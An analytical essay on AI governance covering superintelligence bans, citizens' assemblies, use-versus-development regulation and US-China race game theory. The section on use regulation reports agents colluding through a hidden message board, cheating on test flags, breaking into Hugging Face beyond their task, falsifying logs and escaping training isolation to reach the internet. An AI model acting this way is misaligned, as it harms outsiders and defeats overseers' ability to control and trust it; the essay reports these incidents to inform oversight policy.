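Casar shares some of Amodei's hope that AI will bring great benefits. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". The *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly separates useful AI tools from systems that would surpass everyone. The benefits lost to a ban therefore depend heavily on how it defines the systems it covers. A ban on systems that surpass all of humanity would give up benefits that nobody has yet, while the precursor clause could take away models that already help scientists.

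A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the first case. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries some risk of losing all its benefits forever, and that waiting would remove that risk completely. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

risk of building now > length of the delay ÷ years over which people would benefit

For a society that expects to benefit from superintelligence for 1,000 years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it avoids a risk of catastrophe above 1%. For one person with 40 years left to live, the risk would have to be above 25%. Someone with a fatal illness that a superintelligence might cure has even more reason to object to waiting. But the calculation leaves out what people already have and would lose in a catastrophe, so it understates the case for delay. It also holds only if the delay solves the problem, which neither Amodei nor the campaigners can know in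 advance.

A permanent ban is harder to defend than a delay, because it would stay in force even if someone found a reliable way to control superintelligence. Congress could repeal it, but a president could veto the repeal, and the department that enforced the ban would have an interest in keeping it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, defended a ban only as a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The *Statement on Superintelligence* answers the objection more directly by naming the conditions for ending its ban. Sanders and Casar could add those conditions to their bill without allowing anyone to build superintelligence sooner than the statement's signatories would accept.

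## The case for giving the public a say in development decisions

Some advocates want the public to have a more direct say in whether and how fast companies build more powerful AI than the Sanders–Casar bill would provide. In autumn 2026, Sam Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the agency it gives people. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade.

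Advocates of a public say rely on four arguments, and not all of them extend to decisions about development.

### People who bear the risk

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is strongest when the decision affects outsiders, those outsiders can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of asking them. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can opt out by not using it, but Hugging Face had no chance to opt out of its part in OpenAI's hacking test. One example Ovadya and colleagues give is the safety threshold that an increasingly capable model must meet before release.

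Decisions about whether and how fast to build frontier AI meet these conditions more clearly than most decisions about use. If humans could lose control of a system, everyone on Earth bears the risk. A particular use usually affects a smaller group, which organisers can approach directly. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, says the government now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and draws on people harmed by such systems. Tang calls the result a "social licence" for those systems. The argument from risk therefore supports giving the public a say over both development and use.

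This argument doesn't support giving every person exposed to a project's risks a veto, because then nobody could build a road. People who would lose from a slowdown, such as patients waiting for a cure, deserve a say on the same grounds. Elections already give people an indirect say, but only in their own country. Kenyans face risks from American models but can't vote in American elections, so the argument leads some advocates to want a global process.

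### What experts miss

Experts who trained in the same places and work for the same few companies may share blind spots. *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) describes the WeBuildAI project, in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers tested the algorithm on past data, it sent more donations to organisations in poor areas than human staff had.

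The Condorcet jury theorem shows when a group can outperform its members. Suppose a question has one right answer and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is only 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Variety helps because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake.

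Ordinary people often know things about a use of AI that its designers don't, such as how a benefits office treats claimants. Few have experience that would help them predict whether a new training method will produce a deceptive model, and people who all heard the same briefing would share its errors. So this argument mainly supports giving the public a say over AI's uses. It also gives some support to a say over development, because the right pace of development depends partly on what people want AI for. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, complains that the statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentions society only as a beneficiary.

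### Companies that judge themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, but nobody would supervise the new authority, which the companies fund.

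This is a good reason for an outside check on development, where companies now make most of the judgements themselves. It is a weaker reason for a public say over uses, which courts and sector regulators already oversee to some extent. But an outside check does not have to involve the public. A regulator with good technical staff could provide it, and could inspect a company much more thoroughly than a group of citizens could.

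The case for involving citizens is stronger when the government has its own reasons to favour speed. According to Austin, President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI development. People chosen by lot don't need to win an election or protect a career in AI, so they may judge such a government's decisions more freely. They would still depend on specialists for the facts.

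### Decisions that last

A limit on the pace of AI may have to last for years, through several changes of government. A rule with wide public support would be harder to drop than Biden's executive order on AI was. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies claims that public participation builds deep legitimacy, makes decisions more resistant to capture and helps break deadlocks between governments and companies.

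Those claims are ambitious, and they depend on people outside the assembly hearing about it and trusting it. An assembly of 1,000 would include about one in 8 million of the world's people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on such temporary groups and should study lasting publics instead. A trade union or a political party can keep up pressure long after an assembly ends.

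If public acceptance makes rules last, that is a reason to give the public a say in rules on AI's uses as well as its development. The argument matters most for pacing AI development, which achieves little if the next president abandons it. But bad decisions can last as long as good ones, so wide acceptance isn't evidence that a decision is right.

### A world assembly on the pace of AI

Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to confirm that companies keep their promises. Landemore and Tang argued in September 2026 that this isn't enough. They compare a shared slowdown to a hunt that succeeds only if every hunter stays at their post, so companies and countries need assurance that the others will keep to it. Evaluators can see inside a company, but the company brings them in and defines the risk thresholds they apply. Rival companies have little reason to be reassured by that, and rival governments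 have even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness whom all sides find credible. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments.

Both have long favoured selection by lot. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made the case for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, and Tang has also tried it. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about deepfake advertising scams, then chose 447 people to mirror the population.

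A worldwide lottery would raise a harder problem. If organisers filled 1,000 seats in proportion to population, India would have about 180, China 170 and the United States only 40, and the American government might not accept the assembly's verdict. Giving the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, more seats could reassure them, but the assembly would then represent humanity less accurately.

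An assembly independent of every government would also have no police or courts to enforce its decisions. In August, Landemore compared the force of a global agreement on AI principles to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and countries can suffer for violating it. Countries that refused to cooperate on AI might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. This threat is weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

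Landemore also wrote that assemblies need official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which only public authorities can provide. She suggested that the United Nations convene the final global assembly. This creates a dilemma for the September proposal, because the more an assembly relies on governments for money and authority, the harder it is to convince those governments' rivals that it is independent. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, at first to discuss climate change. Its record may show whether such a body can stay independent of governments and still influence them.

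The assembly and the evaluators could divide the work. Members might decide, for example, that no company may use a model that doubles the speed of AI research until outsiders have tested it for 90 days. Evaluators would measure the speed-up, run the tests and report the results to the assembly. But if companies could still redact those reports, the assembly could vouch for a slowdown that it couldn't fully check.

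### Release tests, shared data and the United Nations

The Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that worked with Anthropic on its public exercise in 2023, published another proposal, *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, in 2024. Under the roadmap, the public would help design the tests that determine whether a company releases a system, and help set "red lines" that no released model may cross. After a serious incident, "evaluation juries" would decide on a proportionate response. AI companies would also create permanent stakeholder councils, choosing members through some mix of broad sampling, self-selection and expertise.

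The Collective Intelligence Project calls public input "necessary but not sufficient" and also wants to prevent monopolies over data and computing power. Its plan addresses the release of models much better than the pace of development. The public could stop a company from selling a model while the company's engineers kept using it to build the next one.

Mushkani and colleagues treat AI as part of the infrastructure of everyday life, comparable to utilities or schools, and claim a "Right to AI" for the people and communities it affects. This right would let communities help choose a system's aims, data and acceptable risks, which goes beyond having a decision explained or corrected. They argue, among other things, that the public produces the data companies use to train their models. This argument supports giving the public a say over how companies collect data and who profits from it, but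 gives little guidance on how fast anyone should build the next model.

They describe four stages on the way to this right. At the lowest, people are merely consumers who can fill in a survey. At the second, companies invite limited feedback, and at the third, governments set the rules. At the top, citizens govern AI themselves through assemblies, data trusts and cooperatives. Most of the nine projects they review concern particular uses or datasets, such as medical diagnosis, urban planning and translation into African languages. The projects show that people can help design a system they know about, but none of them tests whether a public body could restrain a frontier company.

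The Citizens' Track on AI would work through the United Nations. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). When the first dialogue opened in July 2026, a group including Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute published a white paper on adding a role for citizens (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Local groups around the world would hold community assemblies, and international meetings would set aside "docking points" where officials listen to the results and respond. In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data asked for this to become a standing part of the dialogue.

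By September the organisers of the Citizens' Track on AI were holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Their plan would require little of governments, so it is easier to adopt than a world assembly on the pace of AI development. But officials could listen at every point where the dialogue feeds into official decision-making and still change nothing, and the dialogue has no power to order a company to stop a training run.

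### Measuring how much power changes hands

The Democracy Levels framework, the 0-to-5 scale from Ovadya and colleagues, helps compare these proposals. The table applies it to a hypothetical rule on how long a company must wait before using a new model to improve the next one.

| Level | What the public process adds | How the waiting period would work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company chooses its own waiting period |
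| 1 | Advice | An assembly recommends 90 days, and the company decides |
| 2 | A finished rule | The assembly writes a 90-day rule, which takes effect unless the company uses a set procedure to amend or veto it |
| 3 | Binding force | The company must follow the rule unless an agreed process finds it infeasible |
| 4 | An automatic start | A binding assembly meets whenever evaluators find that a new model greatly speeds up research |
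| 5 | Control of the process | Public bodies also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is at level 0 because the company chose it alone. The Citizens' Track proposes level 1. The release tests in the Collective Intelligence Project's roadmap could be at level 1 or much higher, depending on whether a company had to obey the result.

The framework also helps check claims about past exercises. In its roadmap, the Collective Intelligence Project says Anthropic based the version of Claude it released in March 2024 on the constitution that members of the public had written. But Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic trained only a research model on an edited version of the public's principles, and used one clause in training a model it released. They place the exercise at level 1 because Anthropic hadn't committed in advance to any rule for accepting or rejecting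 what people wrote.

A high level doesn't guarantee that a process is democratic. Meta's Oversight Board makes regular, binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at level 4, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only give advice. Ovadya and colleagues therefore list 13 other qualities to check, including whether participants hear the important evidence, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the authority can legally bind itself. If participants are badly informed, a higher level commits the authority to a poor decision. The levels also don't measure the importance of the subject, so a binding vote on a chatbot's tone would rank above advice on whether to build superintelligence.

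### Whether lay people know enough

The most common objection is that AI is too technical for people without training. Ovadya and colleagues agree that untrained people shouldn't make technical decisions, just as they shouldn't diagnose patients. But many choices about AI depend largely on values, and assemblies on other complex subjects have reached informed decisions after hearing from experts. Xiyue cites France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a national emissions target into detailed policies while debating who should bear the burden. For fields like aviation, Mushkani and colleagues suggest that communities set the aims and specialists work out the technical details.

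In a simple case, evaluators might estimate that releasing a model now carries a 2% risk of a major disaster and that waiting a year would cut it to 1%. An assembly could then decide whether the lower risk was worth a year without the model.

Experts such as Ng and Yudkowsky, however, disagree widely about how large the risk from superintelligence is. Citizens would have to decide which experts to believe before they could weigh that risk, so they couldn't confine themselves to questions of values. This is a serious difficulty, but legislators and judges face it too, and most of them know no more about machine learning than a member of an assembly would. It is a reason to give members plenty of time and access to experts who disagree.

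### Delay, steering and consultation for show

AI may develop too quickly for a long public process to come first. Landemore proposes a quick online consultation that would produce, within months, an interim statement of what people want AI to do and never do. Participants in a slower online deliberation would then discuss, test and revise the statement. Local and national assemblies and, where possible, referendums would follow, and then a global assembly could confirm, amend or replace the earlier versions.

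Even the fastest of these couldn't rule on each new model, so an assembly on the pace of development would do better to set thresholds in advance. A slow process delays development if companies must wait until the assembly has met, but if they may carry on, they could finish building the system before it reaches a verdict. Ovadya and colleagues treat emergencies as a reason to hand over less power, which fits Xiyue's suggestion that assemblies set limits on emergency action beforehand.

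Organisers can also steer the result by choosing the question, witnesses and background papers. An assembly asked "How fast should AI advance?" may never consider whether it should advance at all. Ovadya and colleagues note that an authority can hire an independent body to run the process, but at level 1 the authority still chooses the question. Safeguards include having opposing sides agree on the briefing material and letting members call their own witnesses.

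Landemore's consultation would be especially vulnerable to steering, because it would run on products made by the companies whose conduct is at issue. She acknowledges this and cites an investigation in which The Economist found that the values of 25 frontier models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Using several companies' models might expose some of their biases, but the assembly that she and Tang proposed a month later better avoids the conflict of interest because it would be independent of the companies.

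A well-run process can still be for show. In 2023, OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of gathering public input on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam similarly warn about online platforms that attract participation but give people no real influence. The best protection is a commitment made before anyone knows the result. At level 2, a company that disliked the outcome would at least have to use its veto openly.

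### If the public chooses more risk

Safety advocates who support giving the public a say often expect the public to agree with them, and American opinion gives them some reason to. In five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix (2026) compares in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But polls only broadly indicate what people would think of a particular proposal, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, and people may change their minds after hearing evidence.

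A world assembly would be harder to predict. Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with a greater emphasis on development in Africa and India. Those two regions would together hold more than a third of the seats if organisers allotted them by population. Their members might want AI for their own hospitals and farms and still favour slower development of the most advanced systems. Or they might see a slowdown as a way for rich countries to keep their lead.

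An advocate of strict controls should decide before the assembly meets how to respond to a verdict they oppose. There is a principled case for limiting what a majority can approve, because a majority that accepts a risk of extinction also imposes it on those who voted against it and on children who couldn't vote. The advocate can therefore argue openly for special conditions on irreversible steps, such as a two-thirds majority or the scientific consensus that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires. Because these conditions would let a minority hold back benefits that most people want, the advocate should propose them in advance and let the assembly or a legislature debate them.

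If a fair process still chooses the riskier course, the advocate should accept its authority and keep trying to change the decision by persuasion. Asking a sympathetic executive or official to quietly override it would give up the check on insiders and the public acceptance that justified the assembly. The advocate can still press for measures that are compatible with the decision, such as embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports. Ovadya and colleagues point out that a binding decision can expire after two years, or when a model passes a particular test. An advocate who expects to lose should ask for such a limit, so that assembly members have to reconsider the question when there is new evidence.

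## Whether danger can be stopped at the point of use

Howard's claim that training a model cannot in itself do harm was fairly easy to accept in 2023, when training a language model mostly meant making it predict the next word of stored text. Companies now also use reinforcement learning, in which models use real computers to practise tasks such as searching for information or repairing software. A model can therefore take harmful actions during training, months before anyone outside the company uses it.

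### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well they can break into software. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents behind most of the trouble ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. Some tasks may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

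Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Most had already obtained their flags by cheating and expected the scorer to check how. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

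Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. A few refused. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had falsified small parts of them, which is a reason for regulators to be cautious about relying on a company's logs.

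OpenAI says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and access credentials for the company's messaging system. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they could have changed Hugging Face's private source code, but the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents broke into an account at another service and into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Later they gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The METR investigation did not assess the damage, so the details come mainly from the companies involved.

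The trouble began during training in May, when agents left messages for one another and reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. After a security alert on June 27, staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, a week after the last significant attack.

Other companies have had similar problems. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems. The tests had faulty network isolation. Two affected firms didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

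### An escape during training

On September 20, an OpenAI agent practising a search task on a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and contacted a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

This time OpenAI reacted much faster. According to 北京商报, its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The wider pause, announced on September 25, did not affect ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described resuming frontier training with stronger defences, including offline training environments, and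 using the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in them.

The September incident did less damage than the July one, but it is harder to reconcile with Howard's argument. He could say that OpenAI was using its agents when it tested them in July, and that the harm came from connecting them to software tools. In September the agent was still in training, and the training required it to act.

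### Faster research inside Anthropic

A company can also speed up AI development without releasing anything. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much its models were helping to build better ones. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Their best estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

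The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It also rests largely on tasks with clear right answers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

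AI must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two if it is doubling overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods:

overall speed-up = computation's share + (methods' share × speed-up in methods)

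If methods supplied 60% of earlier progress and computation keeps growing as before, methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, progress in methods rises only with the square root of the labour, so researchers would have to work about 7 times as fast (2.7²). Cotra's range for this required speed-up is 4 to 9, and she thinks the current figure may be about 10 because the easiest discoveries are gone. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

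The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason through problems. AI agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic may have had the same improvement a year later. If so, the acceleration could happen only once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep accelerating it. The public evidence doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

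Faster research harms nobody by itself, but it leaves less time to find a problem in one model before its developer builds the next. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

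### Why rules on use miss these cases

Most use regulation is aimed at people who apply AI to a purpose, such as an employer who screens job applicants or a criminal who wants to break into a hospital. At OpenAI, nobody chose Hugging Face as a target, and there was no customer to check. Anthropic's researchers have a lawful purpose when they use a model to improve its successor.

A court can still hold the company responsible afterwards, as California hopes one will in its lawsuit over the break-in. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful. Liability works less well if the harm is too large for the company to pay for, as it might be if the botnet Amodei fears took over the internet. It also depends on someone discovering who was responsible, and OpenAI itself took a week after the attack ended to do that.

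Legislators could instead define "use" to include a company's own tests and research. They could then forbid developers from running hacking tests without proper isolation, or from using a new model for AI research before outsiders have examined it. Such rules would cover all these cases, but they would bind developers before anyone outside the company used the model, so they would in effect regulate development. An advocate of use regulation could not accept them and still hold that the law should leave development alone.

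OpenAI's safeguards also depended on release, with stronger protections for its public products than for the July test. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

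Those protections would not necessarily have prevented the attack. A hundredfold reduction in the 1,200 agents that communicated would still have left about 12, and it took only one to start the message board. Companies also have reason to remove some safeguards when testing the most a model can do. A development rule would therefore need to require secure isolation and monitoring as well as safer models.

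### Harms that no test of a model can settle

For other harms, the most important facts lie outside the model. A sexualised image from a film an actor agreed to make can be identical to an abusive one made without the actor's consent. Developers can train a model to refuse to undress people in photographs, which would prevent some abuse, but a test before release can't establish whether someone has agreed to a particular image. The EU's ban on nudification apps avoids part of this problem by prohibiting products made for abuse. Laws against making or sharing sexualised images without consent can also apply to people who use general-purpose software.

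With discriminatory decisions, even an accurate test result can mislead. Suppose a tool for detecting benefit fraud catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Two councils each use it on 10,000 claims:

| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest claims flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 85% |

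The tool is equally accurate in both places, but in Council B most of the people it flags are honest. The same thing can happen with two ethnic groups in one town. Honest members of both groups would have the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, but a flag would be much less reliable for the group with less fraud. The developer can't make both measures equal just by improving the test report. The harm depends on what the council does next. An honest claimant may lose an hour if officials check each flag before acting, but may lose the rent money if they stop payments automatically.

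The danger of an influence campaign depends even less on what the model writes. A supporter can ask a chatbot for a paragraph praising a candidate and post it honestly, while a foreign government can post the same paragraph under hundreds of false names. A developer could measure how persuasive its model is before release, but could not learn from the score who will publish the text or under what identity. The company running the model may notice many accounts requesting similar messages, and a social media platform may notice that the accounts posting them are fake. Both kinds of evidence appear only after the campaign has begun.

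Tests can also miss dangers that do come from the model. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company encountered new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not caught, and that it paused access. Testing a model before release therefore does not remove the need to monitor it afterwards.

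### Which rules can reach which harms

The table includes only rules that take effect at the stage named in each heading. A developer could also face liability for any of these harms.

| Harm | Rules on use | Rules on development |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack outsiders during training or testing | Do not apply before release | Can require isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the run |
| AI speeds up research beyond a company's ability to check it | Do not apply unless research counts as a use | Can require outside evaluation or a waiting period |
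| A criminal uses a released model to hack | Can punish the criminal and require customer checks | Can require testing and refusals, which may fail |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Can ban abusive apps, and the making or sharing of images without consent | Can make such images harder to produce |
| Discriminatory decisions | Can require checks on local data, human review and a right to appeal | Can require information about known biases |
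| Influence campaigns | Can require disclosure and action against fake accounts | Can do little about who posts the text |

Break-ins show that AI systems can cause serious harm before they are released. The evidence is less direct for the largest dangers, such as a permanent loss of control, because the incidents so far were small. The strongest argument for development rules is that these failures happened where use rules don't apply, and that more capable agents could do much more damage in the same way. This argument doesn't justify replacing use regulation, which remains the main way to deal with the last three harms in the table.

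Advocates of use regulation could reasonably become more confident if companies trained several more generations of capable agents without another escape and independent evaluators had enough access to confirm it. Evidence that Anthropic's acceleration was a single step would also strengthen their case, because companies would then have more time to fix problems. A steady rise in METR's estimate, from about two towards three or four, would favour limits on development, particularly if outsiders could see the evidence that AI was responsible. An escape from a well-isolated system would also favour limits, because it would show that better security alone isn't enough.

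Better records of smaller incidents could change minds on either side sooner. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents clearly violated people's intentions. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. If companies recorded whether each failure began in training, testing, internal use or customer use, legislators could see where most of the serious ones start. Legislators would need to consider severity as well as the number of failures, since a thousand bad answers from a chatbot may matter less than one escape.

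## Whether limits on development can hold when rivals keep building

A limit on development slows only those who obey it. If a rival keeps building, the limit may only change who builds the first dangerous system. According to Landemore and Tang, the main argument American companies and officials make against binding rules is "If we slow down, China wins."

Landemore and Tang see a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. A company that wants to avoid a limit at home can always cite competition with China, so Landemore and Tang think American companies would lose their best excuse for racing one another if the two governments ended the international race.

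### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game that comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone, which lets the stag escape. All of them prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay. People often describe the AI race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does.

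Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose two countries each choose whether to pace AI development or race, and a higher number means a better result for the country choosing:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country paces | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, the country can expect:

- from pacing: 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

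A government does better by slowing down only if the chance that its rival will also slow down is above 2/3. If it puts that chance at 60%, it should race, even though it would rather both slowed down. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 2, when both could have had 4 by slowing down.

If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. Even a government certain that its rival will pace does better by racing, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

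Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as more players join. Suppose six companies lead the field and a slowdown works only if all six take part. If each of a company's five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is only 59%, below the two-thirds that pacing requires.

### Why the answer matters

In a stag hunt, two governments that can see each other pacing AI development have no reason to cheat, so trustworthy evidence is enough to keep them cooperating without a world authority to punish cheating. That is why Landemore and Tang emphasize verification and a credible witness so strongly.

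In a prisoner's dilemma, evidence that a rival is pacing its development doesn't solve the problem, because a government still gains by racing. Somebody has to make racing less attractive. A penalty worth 2 for racing alone would cut its reward from 5 to 3 and turn the dilemma back into a stag hunt. Congress could impose such a penalty on American companies, through fines or a power to block their models, but no court could impose one on the United States or China.

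Countries can still threaten to resume racing if the other side cheats. Suppose each gets a payoff of 4 a year while both pace. A cheater gets 5 a year until its rival notices, and then 2 a year while both race. If the rival notices after one year, the cheater has a total of 7 after two years, compared with the 8 it would have had by pacing. If the rival takes three years to notice, cheating leaves the cheater better off through the fourth year. So quick detection can discourage cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma, unless the cheater gains a decisive lead before its rival can respond.

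Public promises are weak evidence of a government's plans in either game. Even a government that intends to race gains if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint.

### Which game fits

Landemore and Tang assume that nobody prefers the hare. Whether that is true of a government depends on how much it values a lead and how likely it thinks a disaster is. Suppose it values a decisive lead at 6 and a catastrophe at −10, and the other numbers stay the same. If racing alone carries a probability *q* of catastrophe, it is worth:

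6(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 6 − 16*q*

This falls below 4 once *q* exceeds 12.5%. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty from MIRI. With these numbers, a government that accepted 10% would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that believed 20% would be in a stag hunt. A government that agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to race, since it would expect everyone to die whoever won. Campaigners who persuade officials of the danger may therefore change which game officials think they are playing.

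The leading American companies seem more willing than their government to accept limits if their rivals do too. In a September essay, Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman matched the pledge within hours. But admitting evaluators slows a company only a little, so this doesn't show that rivals would match a long delay.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both men seem either to value racing alone highly or to doubt that a shared slowdown would bring much safety.

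Chinese officials sound more worried. President Xi Jinping said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*.

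These statements make it harder to argue that Beijing would never discuss a slowdown. But they don't commit China to any limit on the pace of development, and a government that planned to race could have made the same statements.

### How much time a lone slowdown buys

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Judging by newer figures, it might take less. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in one dangerous field, reporting in October that *Open-weight AI models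 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

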